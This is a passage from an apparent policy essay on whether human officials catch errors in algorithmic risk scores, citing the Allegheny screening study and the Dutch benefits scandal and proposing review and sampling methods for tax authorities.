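The workers used the tool but did not follow it blindly. They still investigated about 45% of calls overall, but they chose more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones than before. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and only about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case in more than half of the investigations where the displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that band. This second result matters because it doesn't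 depend on how the tool measures risk.

The workers were not as good at spotting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory, and 57% of those that the fault had wrongly marked. The 57% figure is more relevant to a tax authority, because the taxpayer who needs protection is usually someone the software has wrongly flagged.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why these reviewers did as well as they did. The reviewers had heard the call, and they had time to open the official records from which the software took its inputs, where the correct values were still visible. They had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a case without a score. The screen also showed them only a number, without an explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault or persuaded them not to check the records.

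The researchers could not vary these conditions, so nobody knows which mattered most. Workers who join after such a tool is introduced may never learn to work without it. The study also measures errors that came from a fault in the data. A worker who can look up the correct value has a good chance of noticing such an error, but may be much worse at noticing that a correctly calculated score is unfair or misleading.

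Green treats this study as an exception to a larger body of evidence. Its result is compatible with that evidence, because in most of the failed reviews he describes, people had little more information than the software did. More recent experiments, such as the galaxy-sorting test by Pesenti and colleagues, don't settle whether human review corrects errors in tax offices, though that test is a reason to vary the mix of cases that reviewers receive.

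### Conditions for a useful review

The information a reviewer can get seems to matter most. The call screeners had the caller's account and the original records. The Dutch reviewers could ask for documents, but when a parent did not answer, they mostly had the same application the model had already scored. HMRC's pilot staff could drop cases because they looked at payroll data that the travel records did not contain. Before referring a case, an authority should be able to name a source the official will consult and the software has not. Without one, the official can only guess or repeat the software's judgment.

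An official also needs authority to act on what she finds. In Allegheny, workers could decline a mandatory investigation with a supervisor's approval, and often did. A Dutch reviewer could approve a correct application, but while the strict reading applied, she had no accepted way to limit the correction for a €100 problem to €100. Even with the legal power to change the result, tired officials will refuse more often if a refusal takes one click and an approval takes a written justification.

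De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on software, while having to account for their decisions reduced it. The Dutch agency sensibly limited referrals to the staff available, but it left out phone calls and reminders that would have taken a few minutes each. Counting only completed files encourages this. An authority could require a second attempt to reach the taxpayer before any refusal, and include that time when it calculates how many cases its staff can handle.

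Reviewers also have to learn which of their decisions were wrong. The Ministerie van Financiën came to the same conclusion and recommended regular exchanges between the people who build a model and those who handle its cases. It also recommended random samples, control groups and attention to what citizens report. Objections alone provide too little feedback. The 93,000 Dutch reviews led to about 3,700 objections, about one for every 16 decisions to reduce or stop a benefit. When an objection succeeds, the authority should tell the original reviewer and correct that case in the model's training data.

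Showing officials the software's suggestion only after they have made a preliminary decision can also help. Green mentions experiments in which people did better this way. A tax official could read the nurse's receipts for her moving costs, note whether to allow the claim, and only then open the score and the reason for it. If the score didn't match that decision, the official would have a specific question to resolve. The score could not sway the official's first judgement, and the official, unlike the Dutch reviewers, would know what had looked odd.

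### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

A tax authority can judge whether human review corrects errors by comparing how often officials override the software when it is wrong with how often they override it when it is right. To do this, the authority has to establish the correct answers independently. The share of all recommendations that officials override is the simplest measure, but a poor one, because an official who overrides one in ten at random has the same rate as a colleague who overrides only the one in ten that is wrong.

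A tax authority can estimate how often its staff wrongly refuse claims by having a second official review a random sample without seeing the score, the first decision or the first official's name. Suppose staff have reviewed 10,000 flagged claims and refused 6,500 of them. The authority draws 400 at random, including 260 refusals, and the second officials would have allowed 39 of those 260, or 15%. The true share probably lies between about 11% and 19%, so the authority should expect between 700 and 1,250 wrongful refusals among the 6,500. Where the two officials disagree, a third should decide, because the second can be wrong too.

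The sample should also contain unlabelled returns that the filter had passed, which the random selection in German law would supply. An authority can test whether the label "high risk" influences officials by attaching it at random to some copies of closed cases, so that no taxpayer is harmed. If officials refuse many more claims when a file carries the label than when the same file doesn't, the label is influencing them.

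But a second reading of the file would have missed most of what went wrong in the Netherlands. If a parent's payslip never reached the file, both officials would refuse her, and their agreement would count as a success in the test. For at least part of the sample, the reviewers therefore have to contact the person again, by telephone if letters have failed, and ask the employer or the nursery for records.

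They should also report any result they consider correct under the rules but out of proportion to the fault. Two officials who applied the strict reading would have agreed that the cleaner in Rotterdam owed €11,000. The agency would have learned from their agreement that its staff were consistent, but it would have had to ask them separately about proportion to find that the rule itself was the problem.
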